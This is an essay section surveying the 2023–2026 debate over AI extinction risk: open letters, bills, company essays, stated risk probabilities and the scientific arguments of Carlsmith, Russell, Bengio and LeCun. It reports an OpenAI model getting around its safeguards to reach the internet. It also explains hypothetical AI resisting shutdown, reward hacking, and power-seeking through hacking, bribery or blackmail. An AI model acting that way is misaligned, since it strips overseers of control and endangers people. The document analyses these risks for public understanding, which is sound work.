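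The title of a July 2026 joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, refers to limiting the speed of development, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a stop.

The letter of 13 October 2026 was narrower and more practical. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of hacking. The body would set standards for containing such systems while developers test them, and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists wanted developers to begin by keeping frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent supervision. They thought voluntary promises were not enough. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* gives the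 number of signatories as 420.

LeCun again did not sign. He argues that the recent security incidents were mainly failures of engineering and do not point to an existential risk. That is a reason to reject the wider fear, but it is hardly a reason to reject this letter, since a containment standard is a remedy for bad engineering. (He may have had other objections. He has long opposed rules that would burden researchers and open-weight models.)

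### What a signature commits someone to

The more a statement specifies, the fewer people are likely to agree with all of it. Signing the pause letter meant accepting a threshold, a minimum length and a role for governments, so Altman could object to the threshold and Yudkowsky to the length. The 2023 sentence on extinction leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might come and what anyone should do about it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and wants companies to pay for more research could honestly sign it, and so could someone who puts the risk at 90% and wants governments to close the data centres.

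The signatures are therefore good evidence that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not consider the fear of extinction absurd in May 2023, but they show very little about what the three men would agree to do. None of them signed the equally short 2025 statement calling for a ban, although its conditions also left room for disagreement. People could sign it whether they expected scientists to reach a consensus in five years or never.

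A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Hinton was already worried about AI when the March 2023 letter came out, but he did not sign it because, he later explained, he did not want to criticize Google or other companies publicly while he worked for Google. He left in May and quickly became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. He told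 CNN the next day that he feared the use of AI to make itself more intelligent, not what current models can do.

Within days, several people confirmed what Coxon had said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of more than 10% in reply to Coxon, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He shared Coxon's fear but not his verdict on the company, which Hubinger thought was trying its best. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need a good deal of luck at the current pace. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

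Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others in 2016, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These replies suggest that Coxon is not a lone eccentric, but they do not show how common his view is, because the companies employ thousands of people and those who disagreed had less reason to post.

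Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's post. In January he had already written nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI and judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) reports. In September he also asked the whole industry to slow down while safety research caught up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

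Altman replied that he agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). Musk also agreed, and The Indian Express counts Hassabis among the supporters. The heads of four rival laboratories had rarely agreed on anything so quickly. But "pace the frontier" is also a short text, and it does not specify how much to slow down, for how long or who decides. By the end of November, Amodei and Altman were emphasizing different answers to those questions.

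Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Huang called the worries "made up". Martindale adds that the Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering, and that supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on a slowdown than Western frontier companies.

Trump called the fear a "hoax" and argued that whoever wins in AI wins the world, according to NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI*. Hinton thought the president was ill-advised and did not understand AI. He compared winning a race to superintelligence with winning a global nuclear war.

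The two comparisons make different assumptions about whether people could control a superintelligence. Being first would bring enormous power if the owner could control it, and Trump would then have good reason to fear coming second. Otherwise, being first would bring no advantage, and the United States would lose much less by slowing down than Trump supposes. Arguments about China cannot settle the question of control, although politicians often use them as if they could.

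### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, took a much harder line than Amodei. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A summary had circulated earlier, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill to 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy their most advanced systems. An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force it to dissolve.

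Sanders and Casar have defined the systems their proposed ban would cover in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* sets a higher threshold, requiring a system to exceed humans across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that chatbots already match people across a broad range of tasks, in which case the summary's wording would outlaw products that millions of people use. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of its other abilities, but neither explains how an official would test for that.

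Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's plan to slow down if people know roughly when AI will become dangerous. His plan makes more sense if nobody knows and slower progress would give people time to find out.

Casar described a broader danger than Coxon did, warning that superintelligence could kill countless people if either "the wrong humans" or an out-of-control AI wielded it. Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported a ban without predicting disaster. He thought superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong.

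The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. At the United Nations that week, world leaders spoke in favour of restraint. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation urgently needed practical measures.

### The White House accord and the New York hearing

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They made voluntary promises to use internal controls and outside auditors, but CNA notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. As with the one-sentence statement of 2023, people who disagree about the danger could all sign it. Amodei and Huang, for example, could both accept voluntary audits.

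Trump presented self-regulation as sufficient. Hinton replied that nobody can rely on companies to regulate themselves when they have so much money at stake, NDTV reports. On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep the United States ahead in the technology and protect Americans' interests. Trump has officially renamed AI "super intelligence", so his government now uses the term for systems that most researchers would not call superintelligent.

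The New York City Council held a hearing on the danger the next day. It was considering proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, to require outside approval for systems used in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described AI companies as reckless. Coxon told the council that a startup's habit of moving fast and fixing things later works for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control on the current path. He said this "could" end in extinction but didn't say how likely that was.

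Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for states and cities. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer also supported regulation but refused to estimate the risk, saying that any of a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Dwyer added that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Taken literally, that condition is stricter than anything in the White House accord. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, did not send a witness.

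Governments' actions did not always match their words. In October the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. It also stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI*. That is surprising because the president describes the danger as a hoax, although an official could block a model because of its hacking abilities without believing that it threatens human existence. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology policy, said the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

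### November and December 2026

During a panel at the New York Times' DealBook conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier AI models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

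The strength of Hodak's objection depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, not on how dangerous AI is. As long as the leading models need huge data centres, inspectors could watch a few dozen sites and ignore personal laptops. If better methods let developers train such models on little computing power, enforcement would have to reach far more people, and Hodak's objection would be much stronger. A temporary pause avoids some of this difficulty, but the permanent ban Sanders proposes would eventually run into it.

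Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. According to Common Dreams, he told the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence was inevitable, and thought a good future probably required companies to depart from the "default path". Meta had opposed a coordinated slowdown in September. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to require it. Politicians went further, with Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders repeating his demands now that Democrats had won the midterm elections.

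Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger was authoritarian people with powerful technology. Although she and Huang would agree on little else, both dismiss the threat of a superintelligence.

On 30 November, four years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Amodei published a second part of his essay. He still thought a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), but he now set out what a law should contain:

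- developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally;
- independent auditors would check them;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have, under rules modelled on bank supervision;
- the government could block a model;
- above certain levels of capability, it could stop training or deployment whenever adequate assurances of safety were missing, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger.

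The last item in Amodei's plan reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator normally has to find a hazard before it can stop a company, but under this plan the company would have to show that its model was safe enough. Musk wanted something similar in 2017, and both proposals face the same difficulty, because nobody has agreed on a test for safety.

Amodei also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the government could extend, before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait was meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei said that such self-improvement did not exist yet but might soon.

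Anthropic adopted weaker measures at once. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Its self-imposed wait was thus between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wanted the law to impose on everyone. This fits Amodei's argument that voluntary promises fail as soon as one company breaks them. Even so, six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as he said, American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Contrary to Musk's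 2017 argument, these cases suggest that a company will sometimes hold back alone for weeks, but neither shows that it would do so for years.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They wanted limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before it crossed each new threshold. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. If people cannot follow what a system is doing, they cannot check that it is still serving them, and they may end up approving whatever it recommends. Altman and Brockman said they would rather not build superintelligence at all than give up humanity's control over its future.

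The two essays overlap a good deal but treat competition differently. Altman and Brockman wanted to preserve it, partly because it stops any one company from acquiring too much power, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Amodei put more weight on the government's power to stop a company. He also supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI technology such as Nvidia's chips, which would make sense if he wants to slow down at home but fears that China will not. The head of Microsoft's AI division called for regulation in the same week, Portfolio reports.

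Tallinn has invested in both Anthropic and Google DeepMind and helped found Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In early December, he told the BBC that he expected "the extinction of humanity within a few years" if nobody stopped AI from escaping human control. He argued that AI now accelerates its own progress, so people have to stop training new models. He said they could keep using existing models in the meantime, according to Albeu's *Anthropic investor calls for AI brakes*. He did not think any government had understood what was coming.

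Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only two weeks earlier, according to HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic*. One of its main investors was now asking for a halt that its chief executive considered undesirable. Critics told the BBC that big developers might use restrictions to protect themselves from smaller competitors, and others asked why the industry could not regulate itself. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said people should be concerned about the speed of AI development but not alarmed. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke of potentially catastrophic risks and wanted cooperation with China to keep AI under control, according to ERR's *Jaan Tallinn*.

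### Stated probabilities

Many of these people have also given a probability, or a rough equivalent. The table includes the event each speaker meant, as far as they specified it.

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "reasonable" | human extinction | none reported |
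| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | 20% | annihilation | none reported |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | death of all humans | ten years |
| Jacob Coxon | October 2026 | over 50% | loss of control, on the current path | none given |
| Jaan Tallinn | December 2026 | "expected" | extinction, if AI escapes human control | a few years |
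| Jensen Huang | by October 2026 | "virtually no chance" | human extinction | until 2030 |
| Yann LeCun | by 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none given |

Ranking the speakers by their figures is a mistake, if only because the figures cover different time spans. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction in ten years and another gives 20% in thirty years. If each thinks the risk is the same every year, a total risk *P* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). This is about 1.05% for the first person and about 0.74% for the second. Over thirty years, the first person would expect a risk of about 27%, compared with the second person's 20%.

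News reports sometimes change the time span of a risk estimate. In 2024, Hinton's estimate covered thirty years, but NDTV includes him among those who see a 10–20% chance "within the next decade". For a 20% chance, shortening the period from thirty years to ten triples the yearly risk, from 0.74% to about 2.2%.

The assumption of a constant risk is also unrealistic. Most people who fear superintelligence think the danger will be small until someone builds it and then rise steeply. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 could agree with Huang that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 and still put the risk by 2040 at 30%. Huang's remark about 2030 conflicts with Coxon's prediction about the end of the decade, but not necessarily with anything Hinton has said.

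The estimates also cover different events. Amodei's 25% could include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war, neither of which Hubinger was counting. Tallinn thinks extinction would follow if AI escaped human control, but someone could agree with that and still think such an escape very unlikely. Coxon's estimate concerns an earlier step, and he described only the current path, which he was trying to change. The estimates can safely be compared only in rough terms. LeCun's is far below the figures of 10% or more that others gave, and no plausible difference in definitions could explain a thousandfold gap.

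### Huang and Hinton on whether such numbers are scientific

Huang attacked Hinton's 10% estimate in October on The Ezra Klein Show, a podcast. According to Geo News (2026), he said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," and argued that no research supported such predictions. Hinton answered on CNN that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, so Huang's confidence was misplaced. He also mentioned Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

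Huang is right, as Abbass was about p(doom), that Hinton's 10% isn't based on a record of similar cases. But Huang's own "virtually no chance" isn't either, so if the lack of data rules out Hinton's estimate, it also rules out Huang's.

Huang could reply that the two claims do not deserve equal treatment, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. That is a decent reason to start from a low figure, but it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. His choice of date helps him more. To defend "virtually no chance" by 2030, he needs only to show that a few years is too short for anyone to build a system that could kill everyone, without settling whether people could control one.

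Hinton's position depends less on a precise estimate of the risk than his critics suppose. He argues that even a fairly small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because extinction would be irreversible. It therefore hardly matters to his argument whether the true figure is 5% or 15%, and Dwyer made roughly the same point to the New York council. But both still need some numerical estimate.

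The earlier example of self-driving cars shows why, since a year's delay there was worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% has to believe that the delay would remove about one part in 67 of it. Someone who puts it at 20% needs to believe that the delay would remove less than one part in a thousand. But if LeCun is right that the total risk is below 0.01%, no delay could reduce it by enough. The disagreement between 1% and LeCun's figure can therefore decide whether a year's delay is worthwhile, even though the disagreement between 1% and 20% may not. The difference between 1% and 20% would matter again for a permanent ban, which would forgo far more benefit than a year's delay.

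### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Huang also thought the warnings themselves were harmful and doubted that frightening the public did any good. Critics with very different politics have made a more specific version of this argument since 2023. When the pause letter appeared, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing with AI.

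Part of this charge is a prediction about public opinion, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, and others read headlines about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

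Participants who read catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but remained as concerned about immediate harms as before, which suggests that the headlines did not distract them from those harms. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people have a limited supply of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. But the participants saw only a few headlines in one sitting, years after most had first heard of AI, and months of frightening news might affect them differently.

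Hoes and Gilardi did not test the critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in politics. Their experiments measured worry, and a respondent can be very worried about everything on the list, whereas a legislature has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The events of autumn 2026 offer only anecdotes about crowding out, and not all of them favour the critics. New York's council held a hearing about extinction while considering rules on disclosure and whistleblowers that would also help with ordinary harms. Sanders asked for a moratorium on data centres along with a ban on superintelligence. A proper test would count the hearings and laws on bias, jobs and privacy before and after September 2026, and see whether they fell as those on extinction rose.

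## The scientists' arguments for and against the threat

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best-known scientists who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They word the argument differently but rely on much the same reasoning. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out that reasoning step by step in a long report, and his version is the easiest to check.

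### The argument step by step

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would allow them to do.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
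4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He judged each claim assuming the earlier ones were true. He called a system "highly capable" if it was better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. His argument does not depend on the systems being conscious.

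The claim that safe systems will be harder to build rests on how developers train AI. They adjust a modern system until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing a goal into it line by line, and the measure can differ from what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players despite catching fire and crashing into other boats.

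That program was harmless because it could do nothing outside its game. The reason to worry about a more capable program is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it earns 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.99 points. If it first presses a button that disables the person, without losing points for doing so, it can expect 1 point. A robot that maximizes its score will press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a dislike of people.

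Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved more generally that in many simplified environments of this kind, most possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. A machine that has shut down can reach only one outcome, while a running machine can still reach many, so a goal picked at random probably favours one of the many. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AI from such proofs and argues that the leading ones face five challenges. One clear limitation of the proof by Turner and colleagues is that it describes perfectly optimal agents with goals picked at random, whereas developers build imperfect agents and do not pick their goals at random.

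In the last step of the chain, people fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith observed that a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but radioactive material is not trying to spread. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. It could hack computers, pay or blackmail people to work for it, influence politicians or develop weapons.

He did not think people were bound to lose such a contest. He found it plausible that AI systems would eventually steal money or seize infrastructure, that people would contain them, and that recalls, new laws and international agreements would follow. People have already held back from human cloning, and nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power. But these responses could fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents. They could also fail if safe methods cost more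 than risky ones, because careful developers would then fall behind. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until open resistance was worth the risk.

### Why Hinton, Bengio and Russell are worried

Hinton's case starts with the claim that computers can share what they learn far more efficiently than brains can. Thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each study different data and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy has learned what any of them learned. When he left Google in 2023, he told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them had found out. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which carry very little information by comparison. This part of his case is strong, because developers already train large models across many chips in roughly this way.

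He then asks how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the only example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, and he thought it had taken a lot of evolution to make that possible. In 2025 he proposed that developers try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI.

This generalization is weaker than his point about learning. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build AI. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun offers a counterexample from his own profession. Discussing whether AI will do science by itself, he compares scientists to the supervisors of doctoral students. AI systems may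 be better than people at solving individual problems, he says, but "we will still be their boss". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a student depends on the supervisor for money and a degree, is not vastly more intelligent, and cannot make a thousand copies of himself. LeCun also notes that the purpose of a doctorate is for the student to become independent.

In a 2019 discussion, several years before he became one of the most prominent people warning about AI, Bengio argued that a smarter agent finds more ways to follow a rule while defeating its purpose, and that a more powerful agent does more damage when it does. He also feared that one greedy or foolish person could unleash a dangerous AI even if everyone else was careful. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he described how a system trained to maximize a reward might discover that the surest way to get it is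 to take over whatever delivers it. The system would then have a reason to stop people from taking back control.

Yoshua Bengio has since proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. If that worked, Carlsmith's argument would not apply to it, because the argument depends on systems that make plans. The difficulty is commercial, since companies can charge more for an assistant that books a flight than for one that only predicts which flight you would like.

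Russell asks how people can retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, a question he repeated to NDTV in November 2026. Doing so forever is very demanding. Even with a 99.9% chance of staying in control each year, people would have about a 63% chance of losing control within a thousand years.

Russell described a slow and a fast way for people to lose control of AI. In the slow way, an office worker teaches an AI to do his job, governments and universities do the same at every level, and people gradually lose the ability to manage without it. That could happen without any system seeking power, so Carlsmith's argument does not cover it. In the fast way, machines decide that people are a threat. Russell imagined that they might divert the sun's radiation from the Earth for a few days or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. These examples weaken his case because he did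 not suggest how a machine could do either. Carlsmith's examples of hacking, bribery and weapons are much easier to believe.

Russell also assumes in his question that the machines will already be more powerful than people. His critics mostly dispute that assumption or argue that people can choose the machines' goals.

### The exchange between LeCun and Russell

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and they do not try to dominate one another. LeCun took this as evidence that the drive comes from living in groups.

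Scientists argued about the article on Facebook, and a website preserved their comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell replied with the coffee robot, which has no instincts at all. LeCun said he understood the example but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them goals without safeguards. He gave five reasons, each of which has a reply, though Russell did not make all of these replies himself:

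| LeCun's objection | The best reply |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason left to protect itself. | Many valuable tasks, such as running a business, never end. |
| Only a fool would leave safeguards out of the goal of a very powerful machine. | Facebook's software reached billions of people, and Facebook still gave it the wrong goal (Russell). |
| Developers can add new terms to the goal when it causes trouble. | A system that pursues the old goal has a reason to prevent the change. |
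| Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack. | Software could keep backup copies in many places (Carlsmith). |
| A machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power. | The defender would also be powerful, and its goals could also be wrong (Bengio's reading of Russell). |

LeCun and Russell both cited Facebook to support their arguments. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He thought this was how things should work, with people noticing a measure's bad side effects and changing it. Russell answered that this proved his point, since a company full of clever people had chosen the wrong goal for an extremely powerful system. Both are right, because Facebook made the mistake and also corrected it, but its software had no way to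 resist the correction.

LeCun also claimed that an existential threat would have to be designed as one. Russell countered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed. He argued that fossil-fuel companies had pursued profit and outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. Climate change may not be strictly existential, but it shows that an enormous danger can arise without anyone intending it.

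Zador thought killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because people would retaliate. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation could just as easily put a force field around its off switch. Russell found the force field alarming too, because he wants to avoid machines that nobody can switch off.

By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed that designing goals is hard and that no one can foresee every consequence of a goal. LeCun suggested that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad, unchangeable goal and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio suspected that they also differed over how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not be. For a population of eight billion, the remaining 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected eight million deaths.

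### Can developers build safety into the goal?

LeCun compared the coffee robot to a car and asked, "Why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" His remedy works for the robot as described. If its designers subtract half a point for disabling anyone, pressing the button earns it 0.5 points and leaving the person alone still earns 0.99, so it doesn't press the button.

But the designers have penalized only one action, so the robot could still gain by locking the kitchen door behind it or telling the person that the coffee was already made. Richard Mallah, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, argued that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies are under pressure to sell AI before getting them right.

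LeCun expected only part of a machine's goal to come from a list. People could train the rest, much as they teach children to behave. He thought machines would be easier to control than children because developers can change a machine's goals directly. If a machine became too clever for people to set its goals, he suggested using an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a technique in which one neural network generates images and a second judges them. Bengio, whose laboratory invented that technique, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the generator keeps improving against it, the generator ends up producing whatever the judge favours.

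Russell wanted to change the goal in a different way, by making the machine uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Imagine a robot that sees a 60% chance that its next action will help its owner, worth 1 point, and a 40% chance that it will do harm, worth −1. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it waits and lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be harmful, it gets 1 point in the good case and 0 in the bad one, so it can expect 0.6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If *u* is the uncertain value of the action, the general rule is

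E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the value the robot can expect if it defers to its owner. The right side is the value it can expect from the better of its two alternatives, acting regardless or switching itself off.

This is an elegant answer to the coffee problem, but it depends on the owner judging correctly. A robot that understood the consequences much better than its owner might do better by ignoring him. The advantage of waiting also disappears once the robot is certain what *u* is. The result shows that a safer design may be possible, but it does not make existing systems safer, because the companies that build the leading language models do not train them this way.

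### Are language models a path to superintelligence?

LeCun also argues that people fear the wrong kind of AI. In his conversation with Manyika, he says machines will without question match human intelligence in every domain one day, but he expects this to require several conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks language models have three limits. They learn by predicting every detail of their data, which works for words but fails for video because nobody can predict every pixel. They lack a world model, a way to predict how an action would change the world, so they cannot plan properly in new situations. And people can train them on only so many questions, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic.

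There is some evidence against this objection. NDTV reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude, the company's AI, to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun has partial answers. He says that systems which generate many attempts and pick the best are "no longer pure" language models, and that computers can check proofs and programs automatically, which makes it easier for a system to improve at them. He should therefore expect early success in mathematics, and a result there does little to answer his doubts about the physical world. However, hacking also takes place inside computers, and an attacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, so a system could be dangerous even if it understood less about falling objects than a toddler does.

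LeCun is now trying to build the kind of system he says is missing, one that plans with a world model. If he succeeds, he can no longer cite its absence as a reason not to worry, and his argument will depend on whether developers can give such a system a safe goal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence. He argues that people who fear it treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October 2026 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he needs to assume only that later models will keep improving until they surpass humans.

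Pinker is right that slow experiments would hold back even a highly intelligent machine, and this counts against stories in which an AI invents new physics in a few days. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a general or all-knowing intelligence. A system that was better than people at hacking, strategy and persuasion would meet his definition even if it was very bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

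### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument that it is too early to work on the threat came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning laboratory and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, so nobody could usefully solve the problem.

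In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Ng's remark is about a side effect that might appear long after people had settled the planet. Russell thinks people would need to be able to control advanced AI as soon as it exists, just as settlers would need air as soon as they landed.

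Ng had a reasonable point in 2015. Research on controlling a machine that nobody knows how to build may well be wasted, and much of the early theory assumed designs quite unlike today's language models. His point is difficult to make in 2026, because Meta, OpenAI and others openly say that they are building superintelligence. Researchers can also test existing systems for dangerous behaviour, so even those who think superintelligence is decades away now have something to study.

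### AI as a normal technology

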